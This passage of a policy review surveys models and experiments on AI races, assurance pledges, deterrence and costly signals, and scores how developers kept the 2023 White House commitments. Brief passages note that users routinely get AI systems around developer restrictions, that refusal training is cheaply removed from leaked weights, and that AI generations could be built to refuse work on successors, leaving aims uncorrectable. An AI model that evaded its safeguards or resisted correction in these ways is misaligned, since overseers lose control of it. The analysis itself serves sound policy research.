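They also ask how large the deposit should be. A deposit worth more than the gains from domination would be politically impossible, while a feasible one might look trivial to a country enriched by powerful AI. They suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy, or consist of things that AI would not make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts. A state strong enough to overpower its rivals might also simply take its property back. The holder could reduce this risk by destroying the assets at the first sign of an attack, so that the aggressor would have to strike its rivals and the place where the assets are held at the same time.

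That last safeguard works only if the host country dares to destroy valuable American property just as the United States is becoming unstoppable. The United States must also still need the chips. If it had already used them to design its weapons and copied the resulting models to computers at home, losing the chips might make little difference.

In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage suggests that suppliers could make access to advanced chips conditional on safety standards and remotely switch off the chips of buyers who broke the rules. American companies and their partners supply most of these chips, so the penalty would constrain China far more than the United States. Housing American chips abroad would expose the United States to a similar penalty.

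Automatic degradation would not need the third party. A system would monitor for an American first strike, meaning an attack designed to prevent retaliation, and would lock or destroy key American assets if it detected one. Patell and Guest give the example of a switch that cuts power to military data centres. The nearest precedent they find is the "snapback" of United Nations sanctions on Iran. The United States would worry more about false alarms if the penalty were heavier, and a rival would have a strong motive to forge evidence of an American attack. The United States could also build new AI systems outside the scheme, although it would have to pay for them.

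### Giving up the ability to dominate

A state could make itself unable to trample its rivals, instead of giving itself more to lose by doing so. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why a rising state does not calm a declining one by reducing its own future strength, and notes that states sometimes create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes for this reason. Patell and Guest call such steps foreclosure guarantees. Rivals who were sure of such a guarantee would not need to know anything about American intentions, now or after the next election.

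For AI, the guarantee could be that American systems lack dangerous abilities, such as designing novel weapons, or that they refuse to use such abilities even when their operators ask. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can currently guarantee either. Users regularly get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Rivals would also have to believe that the known systems were safe and that no secret ones existed, which is mainly a problem of verification.

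It is also unclear how much the guarantee would have to cover. An AI system that only helped with ordinary science might make discoveries that its owner could turn into weapons, and a ban wide enough to prevent this would give up much of the system's benefit. The system might also help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider having each generation refuse to work on the next unless it carries the same guarantee. But people would then have deliberately built AI systems whose aims they could not correct, and someone could use the same technique to make bad principles permanent.

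A narrower form of foreclosure applies to weapons. An "active shield", a term from Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s, is a weapon that can fire only in response to aggression. It would have to detect an attack reliably even though its owner and its enemy both had reasons to deceive it. A simpler restriction might be more robust. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III missile that disables itself on entering a particular country's airspace, which requires it only to determine its location. Such weapons would reassure a rival only if they made up most of the arsenal.

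Patell and Guest concede that the US government is far from willing to consider escrow, automatic degradation or active shields today, and that it may be right to refuse them.

### Whether modest measures are enough

The measures they think the United States could begin soon are much weaker. It could write respect for national sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave, appoint officials with a record of restraint, open its most secret weapons programmes to more members of Congress, and give Congress more say over a first strike. Several of these could backfire or fall short. New rules for secret AI weapons might convince a rival that the United States was close to having them. One past bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and a sudden attack by AI-derived weapons might meet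 neither condition.

Patell and Guest reply that these measures look hopeless in the models because the models give State B more certainty than any real government has. China does not know whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, or whether the United States would use it to trample China. Suppose China puts these chances at 50, 40 and 40 per cent. The combined risk is 8 per cent, above the example's 5 per cent threshold for attacking. If modest measures halved the last figure to 20 per cent, the risk would fall to 4 per cent and China would wait. If China were certain of the first two, the same measures would lower the risk only from 40 to 20 per cent, and China would still attack.

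This is a good argument for acting early, but this kind of reassurance could disappear quickly. If American AI suddenly began to improve itself and China found out, the first two figures would jump towards 100 per cent, and a 20 per cent chance of aggression would no longer be tolerable. That is also when Rendall and colleagues think preventive war would be most likely. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues, somewhat reassuringly, that neither side is likely to have good enough intelligence to identify the moment. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adds that the gap between the two countries matters more than any threshold. If Chinese systems always stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would probably not lose its standing, and the United States might need to reassure it only while a temporary lead lasted.

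The models' most questionable assumption is that State A gets a decisive strategic advantage. Some writers expect one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the investor and former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive, even against nuclear deterrents. Fearon, whose game Patell and Guest adapted, disagrees in his chapter for Perry World House. He argues that to escape retaliation, a country would have to destroy every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at about the same time, or build a nearly perfect defence. A threatened state could respond with decoys, or smuggle nuclear devices into the attacker's cities.

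In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez about AI and nuclear deterrence, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani stressed that nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real target. They think cyberattacks are the most likely way to cut leaders off from their weapons, but that near-certain success would remain very hard to achieve.

Such doubts change how large a penalty State A needs. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the usual nuclear calculation, in which an attacker weighs the gain from disarming its enemy against the retaliation it would face if it failed. The paper's model of an AI race leaves out retaliation because it assumes that the winner dominates completely. Suppose instead that domination has a value of 100, retaliation has a value of −1,000, and a first strike succeeds 95% of the time. The expected gain is 95 − 50 = 45, so a penalty of 45 would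 restrain even an aggressive state. If the strike succeeds 90% of the time, the expected result is a loss of 10, and no penalty is necessary.

If Fearon is right, existing arsenals already provide most of what Patell and Guest want from a pledge. By contrast, Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming strike thinkable again. A LawAI commentary argues that deterrence, if it survives, will keep the winner of the AI race from ruling the world, and that its collapse would put everyone in grave danger.

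A government acts on its own estimate of these odds, however, and may fear an American advantage that is physically or technically impossible. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) found that a model of American and Chinese rivalry became less stable when "wonder weapons" or the option of a pre-emptive strike were added. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making each side more resilient, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening. In the game, this lowers V_B, the amount State B stands to lose. If resilience cut that loss from 100 to 25, State B would tolerate a 20 per cent chance of an aggressive rival instead of 5 per cent, without having to believe anything State A said.

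## Models of developers deciding whether to race or slow down

The models described so far treat powerful AI as a danger to whoever lacks it. If developers might lose control of their own systems, the leading developer is in danger too, and may want to slow down without a pledge or penalty. After the heads of several American AI companies publicly supported a slower pace in September 2026, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* when profit-maximising companies would slow down without government intervention.

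### When slowing down together pays

The model has two firms that can each change their speed of development at any moment, from zero to one. Safety, meaning the state of safety research or of institutions' readiness, advances at a fixed speed *g* between zero and one. There is no risk while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level that safety has reached. Once it gets ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard, the chance per unit of time of a disaster that ends all their profits. The hazard generally rises as the gap widens. The firms are "pacing" if both advance in step with safety and "racing" if both go at full speed.

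A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability improves and shrinks at rate β as its rival's improves, where α is larger than β. Two level firms therefore see their profits grow at α − β if they race and at *g*(α − β) if they pace. If they discount future profits at rate *r*, each unit of current profit makes pacing forever worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

Racing is harder to value, because the hazard keeps changing as the firms leave safety behind. Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an *effective hazard*, λ. This is the constant hazard that would make racing, from a start level with safety, worth exactly what it is worth under the real one. A constant hazard works like extra discounting, so racing forever is worth

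1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Comparing the two expressions shows that joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing when

λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left side is the danger that the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the profit growth they give up.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α at 2, β at 1, *r* at 3, *g* at 0.5 and the effective hazard at 0.9, in arbitrary units. The hazard exceeds the 0.5 of growth that pacing gives up, so pacing is worth more (1/2.5 = 0.40) than racing (1/2.9 = 0.345). If the effective hazard were only 0.3, racing would be worth 0.435 and both firms would prefer it.

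### What each firm would do

Comparing the value of joint pacing with that of joint racing does not by itself show that either is an equilibrium. However, there is an equilibrium in which level firms pace exactly when pacing is worth at least as much as racing. If racing is worth more, pacing cannot last, because a firm can always secure at least the value of joint racing by racing forever, whatever its rival does.

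Racing stops being an equilibrium only at a higher cutoff, (1 − *g*)α. If both firms slow down, each loses some growth but also faces less growth from its rival, so the sacrifice depends on α − β. If only one firm slows down, its rival's growth doesn't fall, so its sacrifice depends on α alone.

| Effective hazard | In the example | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Only racing |
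| From (1 − *g*)(α − β) to (1 − *g*)α | 0.5 to 1.0 | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 1.0 | Only pacing |

At 0.9, the example is in the middle region. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can achieve this by slowing down on its own. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm with a small lead whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows to the speed of safety until the rival catches up, and then races, it gets 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately.

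The model does not include pledges, but it suggests where one might help. In the middle region, a promise to pace is self-committing, like the promise to cooperate in the stag hunt, so even cheap talk might move the firms from the worse equilibrium to the better one. In the low-risk region, a firm would break the promise even if it fully trusted its rival.

Greater danger, faster safety progress and more patient firms therefore make restraint easier to sustain, but none of them guarantees it. When the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities. The firms also have to start pacing themselves early enough. If their capabilities are already far ahead of safety, firms following the pacing strategy will race, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean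 giving up too much growth while staying in danger the whole time.

### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, *L*, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that the rival sees the capability only when it is deployed. A developer that cheats can then race for a time *L* before its rival responds, which gives it a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* that it can keep permanently.

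Suppose the example's hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. Pacing is worth 0.40. If the lag is 0.3 units of time, cheating is worth about 0.38, so the firms keep pacing. If the lag is 1, cheating is worth 0.41 and they stop. The longest lag at which they keep pacing is about 0.61. If the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag is, and if it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag. Disclosure matters between the two cutoffs, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could provide it.

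However, faster disclosure does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop but never restart, and that learn of a rival's stop only after a random delay. If the delay is too long, a firm that stops first gains too little from its rival's eventual response, and racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. But when each firm suspects that the other may be a fanatic who will never stop, quick news tempts each to keep racing until it sees the other stop, and if both do this, neither stops.

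In one example, this makes the outcome change twice as transparency increases. Suppose each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. Two rational firms can stop together if news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average to arrive. If it takes between roughly 0.6 and 2.3 units, they always race to disaster. If it arrives faster than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore do harm between very suspicious rivals, though the result depends on stopping being irreversible.

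### Commitments backed by sanctions

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) includes pledges in its model of the race. The model is evolutionary, so teams tend to copy strategies that have earned more rather than look ahead. Pairs of teams race for a large prize. A safe team pays a cost in every round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*. An unsafe winner loses everything with probability *p*, the risk of disaster.

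When the prize is large, two cautious teams do better than two reckless ones if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But imitation favours caution only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), because a reckless team also wins whenever it meets a cautious one. With *s* at 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. The range between them is a dilemma zone, where teams learn to be reckless even though they would do better if both were cautious.

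Before a race, the two teams can commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. This gives five strategies.

| Strategy | Commits? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcer | Yes | Safe if the other team commits, otherwise unsafe; punishes cheats |
| Free rider on enforcement | Yes | As the enforcer, but never punishes |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
| Independent safe team | No | Always safe |
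| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |

Under peer punishment, an enforcer slows down a developer that breaks its promise and loses some speed itself. Under institutional punishment, a body outside the race, such as the European Union or the United Nations, slows that developer down, so the model needs no enforcers. Neither form punishes developers that take risks openly, since they have broken no promise.

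In the dilemma zone, commitments help most when punishing others slows the punisher a lot. Enforcers race against any team that refuses to commit, so refusing no longer brings an easy win over a cautious opponent. Commitments are still vulnerable to cheating. Some cheats survive if an enforcer loses as much speed as it takes from the cheat, but safety improves if it gives up only 0.3 to take away 1. Institutional punishment produces a similar pattern, though halving the penalty weakens the results in the dilemma zone.

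Punishing every unsafe team, whether or not it promised to be safe, leads to over-regulation when the risk is low and punishment is cheap and effective. Teams then become cautious even where they would collectively earn more by taking risks. Voluntary commitments avoid this because teams that never promised to be safe go unpunished. But the model includes only the racing teams' earnings. With *s* at 1.5, safety rules count as over-regulation even when the chance of disaster is 30 per cent, because a disaster wipes out an unsafe winner's earnings but does not harm the public. A regulator who counted harm to everyone else would want caution at much lower risks.

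Joining may also cost something in staff time, fees or lost freedom. Han and colleagues include such a cost but do not explore how its size changes their results. Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, does so in a simpler game, in which cooperating costs a player *c* and gives the other player *b*. Two players who commit share a joining cost of ε. An honest pair does better than a pair that refuses and defects if

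*b* − *c* > ε/2,

and a player who has committed does better by keeping the commitment than by cheating if the penalty is larger than *c*. The joining cost drops out of the second condition, as sunk costs do, so it may put off honest players without restraining dishonest ones.

Han found that spending part of an enforcement budget on rewarding players simply for joining can be worthwhile. When the budget was large enough, rewarding players who kept their commitments also worked better than punishing those who broke them. A reward makes joining more attractive and cheating less attractive, whereas a penalty affects only those who have already joined.

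### Restraint with and without a pledge

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can restrain each other without promising anything, because each expects that if it starts racing, its rival will too. This threat is credible because racing is then the rival's best response. In Han and colleagues' model, teams need a promise to establish who may be punished, and a sanction large enough to make cheating unattractive.

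The contrast arises partly because a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model destroys both firms, which gives even a selfish leader some reason to protect its rival. In Han and colleagues' model, another team's accident does not harm a cautious team, which risks only losing the race. Teams in that model also follow a fixed plan and cannot react to what they see midway. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a later evolutionary model, by Domingos and Han, in which players can copy their opponent's last move. When the maximum risk is 10 per cent, the most common strategy is to always be unsafe. At 60 per cent, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 per cent, it is to start safe and then copy. High risk can therefore produce restraint without a pledge in an evolutionary model too.

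Fudenberg and Koh's result depends on two firms knowing the hazard and being able to respond to each other. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion about three laboratories that each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making AI more capable. In Gan's illustrative scenario, racing carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a common rule on these shares would cut it to 6 per cent. A voluntary pledge to follow the same rule would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by raising its share again. If only one laboratory kept the pledge, the others would reduce their shares only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 57 per cent.

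In this model, a pledge to devote more computing power to safety would also reduce the risk less than one might expect. If every laboratory raised the share it devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk would fall only to 54 per cent, partly because the laboratories would respond by racing harder. Gan's laboratories cannot threaten to speed up if another does, and it is this threat that deters the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model from speeding up. Real companies can change course, but they may not see a rival's change soon enough to respond.

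Han and colleagues assume that enforcers and institutions know which teams have cheated, so *q* is 1 in the terms of the audit example. They also treat the choice between safe and unsafe as all or nothing, a simplification that *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) acknowledges. A real developer could keep most of a pledge but skip the most expensive test.

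### From companies to states

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. The basic logic carries over, since two governments that both fear losing control of AI have a similar reason to match each other's restraint. But the threat to resume racing is weaker if a short secret lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. In their model, a developer that cheats gains a lasting lead but never puts its rival out of the race. A state that could do so would be tempted to cheat even if its rival would notice much sooner, and military programmes are likely to be better hidden than commercial ones.

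The institutional version of Han and colleagues' model is harder to apply to states. A government can fine a company or delay its product, but no international body could slow down either superpower's AI programme against its will. States would have to punish each other, for example by withholding chips, and this may hurt the punisher almost as much as the cheat, which is the condition under which cheats survive in the model.

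In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all economically relevant work. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, which would be a catastrophe for both states. The result depends on *C*, the harm from that catastrophe as a multiple of the value of winning safely.

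For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with the lower setting for technological uncertainty, the formulas imply that both race if *C* is below about 1.6 and both pause if it is above about 8.9. In between, each does what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh found the same three regions for firms, which suggests that the pattern does not depend on commercial profits.

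A fourth outcome is possible when the states are unequal. Suppose one state would win 88 per cent of the time if both followed the same policy, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses whatever its rival does, since it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning. A pledge from the leader to pause would then be believable, but the laggard would not match it.

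The moratorium in this model is unusually attractive because a state that pauses can still go on to win safely, whereas an indefinite ban would postpone the prize for both states. The states also choose only once, so neither can catch the other cheating and respond.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between two countries whose stock of computing power keeps growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumes development can reach the frozen frontier, and the less time its rival has to react. In Gan's example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but less than 6 after two years. Deterring secret development therefore takes more and more monitoring, and after about 19 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side. Halving the cost of monitoring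 delays that point to almost 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

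## Experiments on whether people believe costly signals

In signalling models, a rival who sees a costly signal works out who would have been willing to send it and draws the right conclusion. Political scientists have tested whether people do this by having them play games for small sums of money or by describing a crisis to them in a survey. Most of the experiments are about threats, and fewer are about reassurance, which is what most AI safety pledges attempt.

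### Threats that cost nothing

*Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) tested free threats in a game where theory predicts that they will have no effect. Sixteen students played defenders and sixteen played challengers, and each defender faced eight challengers in turn. A "strong" defender did better by fighting any challenge, while a weak one earned 160 points by giving way and 70 by fighting. Challengers knew that a third of defenders were strong, and they could see how a defender had treated earlier challengers. The students played the whole game five times, then played it again with each defender telling each challenger whether it would fight. Nobody else saw the message, so bluffing could not hurt a defender's reputation for honesty.

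Defenders threatened to fight 91 per cent of the time, and the threats deterred early challengers, even though challengers should ignore them because every defender has a reason to make them. The share of first challengers who went ahead was 83 per cent without messages and 38 per cent after a threat. When nobody had yet challenged the defender, second challengers went ahead every time without messages and 52 per cent of the time after a threat. Threats stopped deterring from the third challenger onwards, probably because challengers could by then judge the defender by past conduct.

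Making a threat also seemed to change how the defenders behaved. Weak defenders were 16 percentage points more likely to fight their first challenger once they could make threats, although with only 16 defenders this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

Tingley and Walter suggest that a threat may show that the defender understands that fighting early scares off later challengers. Another possibility is that some people dislike breaking their word. In that case the messages were not quite cheap talk, because those people found lying unpleasant. Everyone also played without messages first, so they may simply have improved with practice. Tingley and Walter think this unlikely to explain such a large change, because the challengers' behaviour had barely shifted over the earlier repetitions.

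### Threats that cost something

Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, ran three experiments to test whether threats work better when the sender sinks costs. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as Fearon's theory predicts, but receivers were no more likely to back down when the sender had done so. Free threats deterred 51 per cent of receivers in an online version and 56 per cent in a laboratory version with participants from MIT.

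The cost in these games was only 2 on a scale of 0 to 10, but Quek had chosen the payoffs so that in equilibrium only resolved senders would pay it. Receivers should therefore have taken payment as proof of resolve. His later survey of 1,707 American adults suggests that a cost of 2 may have been too small to convince them. Respondents read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war over territory. Each respondent read about one of the four kinds of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

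| Kind of cost | Average rating at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (could be chance) |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

High costs generally added credibility, as the models predict. Low costs added none, except when the sender could recover them by carrying out the threat. Quek connects the low-cost result with Fearon's suggestion that a half-hearted signal looks like weakness.

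This could be a problem for anyone designing a signal. In the audit-centre example, a payment just above 3 was enough to prove sincerity, because an insincere state would not have made it. A rival that judges a payment by its apparent size, without considering who else would have made it, may dismiss such a modest sum, or put too much trust in a huge one that an aggressive state would gladly pay.

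Respondents treated two of the costs much as theory predicts. A penalty of 10 and a recoverable cost of 10 create the same incentive, and their ratings were almost identical, at 4.91 and 4.95. Ratings rose much more for reducible costs, mostly because they started lower. All four groups in the first column read about threats that cost nothing, yet their ratings ranged from 3.11 to 4.45. This gap is bigger than the whole effect of a high penalty, and the groups differed mainly in how the question was worded, so small differences between the four kinds of cost probably don't mean much.

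Real decision makers also respond to costly threats. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament. Both tied hands and sunk costs made a country look more resolved to the politicians, as they did to the public. But the politicians varied considerably in how much they believed the signals, and this variation correlated with their general views on foreign policy rather than their military or political experience. The same signal may therefore persuade one minister but not another with similar experience.

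Governments usually interpret signals in meetings, which may make them harder to persuade. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Holmes, 2025) compared groups with individuals in a large experiment. Groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve and changed it less in response to new information. If groups judge hostility the same way, a pledge of restraint would have to overcome what a rival's security council already believed.

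### Promises of restraint

Free promises often work in the laboratory too. Tingley and Walter cite an experiment by Majeski and Fricks in which players of a prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when they could talk first, although a promise to cooperate in this game should carry no weight according to Farrell and Rabin's tests. Tingley and Walter also cite experiments in which people contributed more to a common fund when they pledged face to face than when they pledged anonymously, which is weak evidence in favour of summits. Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, found that even language models playing a security dilemma fought in fewer games when they could exchange messages.

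Costly promises may win undeserved trust. In Bradley's (2024) *Real-effort and Communication*, people sent promises that took more or less effort to make. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, but the senders of those promises were not significantly more trustworthy. When Bradley asked recipients directly, they did not say they thought the laborious promises were more reliable. Quek found almost the reverse, since costs did not change behaviour in a game but large costs raised credibility in a survey. The experiments differ in many other ways, but it seems risky to predict whether a rival will rely on a pledge from whether it calls the pledge credible.

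These laboratory players had no history with each other, and rivals with a long history may be much harder to reassure. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) ran two survey experiments on the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Costly signals of reassurance had the most effect on the people who needed reassurance least. People who already distrusted Iran tended to dismiss the evidence, so the signals polarised opinion further. In signalling models, people who see the same costly act normally change their beliefs in the same direction.

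People also seem to demand more proof of good intentions than of bad ones. *Quick on the Draw* reports a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took it as a credible sign of hostility when a foreign state mobilised a small part of its army, but did not take it as a credible sign of goodwill when the state removed even a large part. For AI, one new military computing centre might undo the effect of several gestures of goodwill, though we can't estimate how many from this result.

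This bias could make Kydd's exchange of small cooperative steps more fragile than it is in his model, which assumes that each side gives friendly acts their proper weight. If both sides undervalue such acts and overreact to unfriendly ones, the range of workable first steps becomes even narrower. The bias may also help explain why players in Yoder and Haynes's laboratory study cooperated less than the model predicts, although a dislike of risk could explain that too.

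Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma*, ran matching survey experiments in China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for AI. In both countries they found signs of the thinking behind a security dilemma, in which each side takes defensive steps without seeing how threatening they look to the other. These signs were stronger among Chinese respondents. Asking people to see the dispute through the other side's eyes, a common remedy, did change the policies they preferred, but often towards escalation. This may be because imagining an opponent's fears also reminds people of what a frightened opponent might do.

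A good record does seem to help. Patell and Guest cite research by Cebul and colleagues showing that a reputation for restraint makes reassurance more credible. A government cannot build such a reputation in the middle of a crisis, which is another reason to start early.

### Whether voters punish a broken promise

Many survey experiments have found that citizens disapprove of a leader who threatens another country and then backs down, although historians have struggled to find this mechanism in real crises. Quek notes research by Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger suggesting that even these audience costs only partly tie a leader's hands, because some of the disapproval may be for threatening force in the first place. A leader faces that disapproval even if they carry out the threat, so it gives them no reason to do so.

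Promises of restraint might have the same problem. Suppose 10 per cent of voters turn against a president for promising an adversary that the United States will hold back on military AI, and another 5 per cent would do so if the president broke it. A poll taken after the breach would show a loss of 15 points, but only the last 5 would have given the president any reason to keep the promise. If some of the first group came back after the breach, breaking the promise could even increase the president's support.

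The evidence on broken assurances is mixed. In 2015 Levy and colleagues found that Americans disapproved more of a president who entered a conflict after promising to stay out. In 2017 Quek found a similar penalty for leaders who broke a commitment to peace. But Takei and Paolino repeated the 2015 experiment in 2023 and did not find the penalty. One failed replication does not show that the penalty is zero, but such an uncertain penalty is a poor basis for a pledge that must hold even when breaking it could bring a decisive strategic advantage. Sending troops to war is also a far more visible breach than quietly skipping a safety test.

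The punishment must also be visible from abroad. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* (2026) points out that a leader's audience costs cannot work as a signal unless people in the target country recognise them. In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2021) found that both ordinary Americans and a group of elite decision makers saw democracies as less resolved than autocracies, although theorists have often argued that democracies should be able to make credible threats more easily because their voters can remove a leader who backs down. Beijing may thus give no weight to the reputation an American president stakes on a pledge.

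Leaders can also misjudge their own voters. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2026) used paired surveys from 2004 to 2024 in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* and found that American foreign policy elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. In a paired experiment, the elites also underestimated how much the public responds to cues from international organisations. A leader who makes this mistake might break a pledge, thinking that nobody at home would care what an international inspectorate said about it. Voters would then punish the leader, but the threat of punishment would not have deterred the breach.

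### From survey respondents to leaders

Using students and online volunteers instead of heads of government may be less of a problem than it sounds. *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments that researchers had tried on both political elites and ordinary people, and concluded that political scientists overstate the difference between the two groups. When researchers gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, the politicians were at least as prone to common errors as other people.

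The experimental settings are a bigger concern. Quek left out the countries' names, history and relative strength to isolate the effect of each cost. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023), in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design*, found that adding context to survey experiments weakens their effects, and that naming the actors changes the results in some situations. A real pledge comes with a lot of context. Quek also told respondents exactly how much the signal cost. A foreign government would have to estimate what it costs an American laboratory to delay a model or admit an inspector, and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

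In Tingley and Walter's laboratory, cheap talk worked best before the players had any record to judge. It may matter less between Washington and Beijing, which have decades of history. But each government has little experience of how the other handles very powerful AI, and a new leader partly resets the record. Tingley and Walter suspect that leaders vary in skill as much as students do, and that early messages can therefore be informative in real disputes.

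None of these experiments tested promises about AI. They dealt with territory, troops, Iran's nuclear programme and small amounts of money, and participants who trusted the wrong partner lost at most part of a modest payment. For a closer test, researchers could present officials with a rival whose lead in AI is growing, vary whether its pledge comes with inspections or a deposit it would lose by breaking the pledge, and ask at what point they would recommend a pre-emptive attack.

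That last question matters because most of the experiments measure how much a signal changes people's estimates on average, while a government's decision to attack depends on its final estimate. An assurance that halved a rival's fear of aggression would be a very large effect in a survey experiment, but it might still leave that rival, like State B in Patell and Guest's game, above the threshold for attacking.

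## How AI developers have kept their public pledges

AI companies have made safety pledges to governments since 2023, and researchers can now compare some of those pledges with what the companies did. Most of the pledges set no penalty for a breach. A company that broke one risked mainly its reputation with customers, staff, investors and regulators, who could punish a breach only if they noticed it.

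### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The original commitments covered only models more powerful than any then available. The companies intended to follow them until regulations on the same subjects took effect, but the White House created no way to check whether they complied.

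Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and gave a company a point for each indicator that its published documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

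The companies scored an average of 53 per cent for keeping their pledges. OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13, although it had signed the pledges only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other ways of tracing AI-made audio and images | 92% |
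| Public reports on what models can do and where they fail | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

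Model weights have two figures because the software company Palantir scores zero in the paper's summary but full marks in its detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero. The high score for watermarks is partly due to the scoring method, which automatically gave most of those points to companies that made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 84 per cent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

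These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company with excellent security might score zero because it revealed nothing about it, for fear of helping thieves. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

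Scores could also be too generous. All 16 companies received a point for joining an AI safety forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US government, whether or not they shared anything useful there. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms makes some abuse impossible to detect. Because the pledge did not define what protecting children required, Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against that goal.

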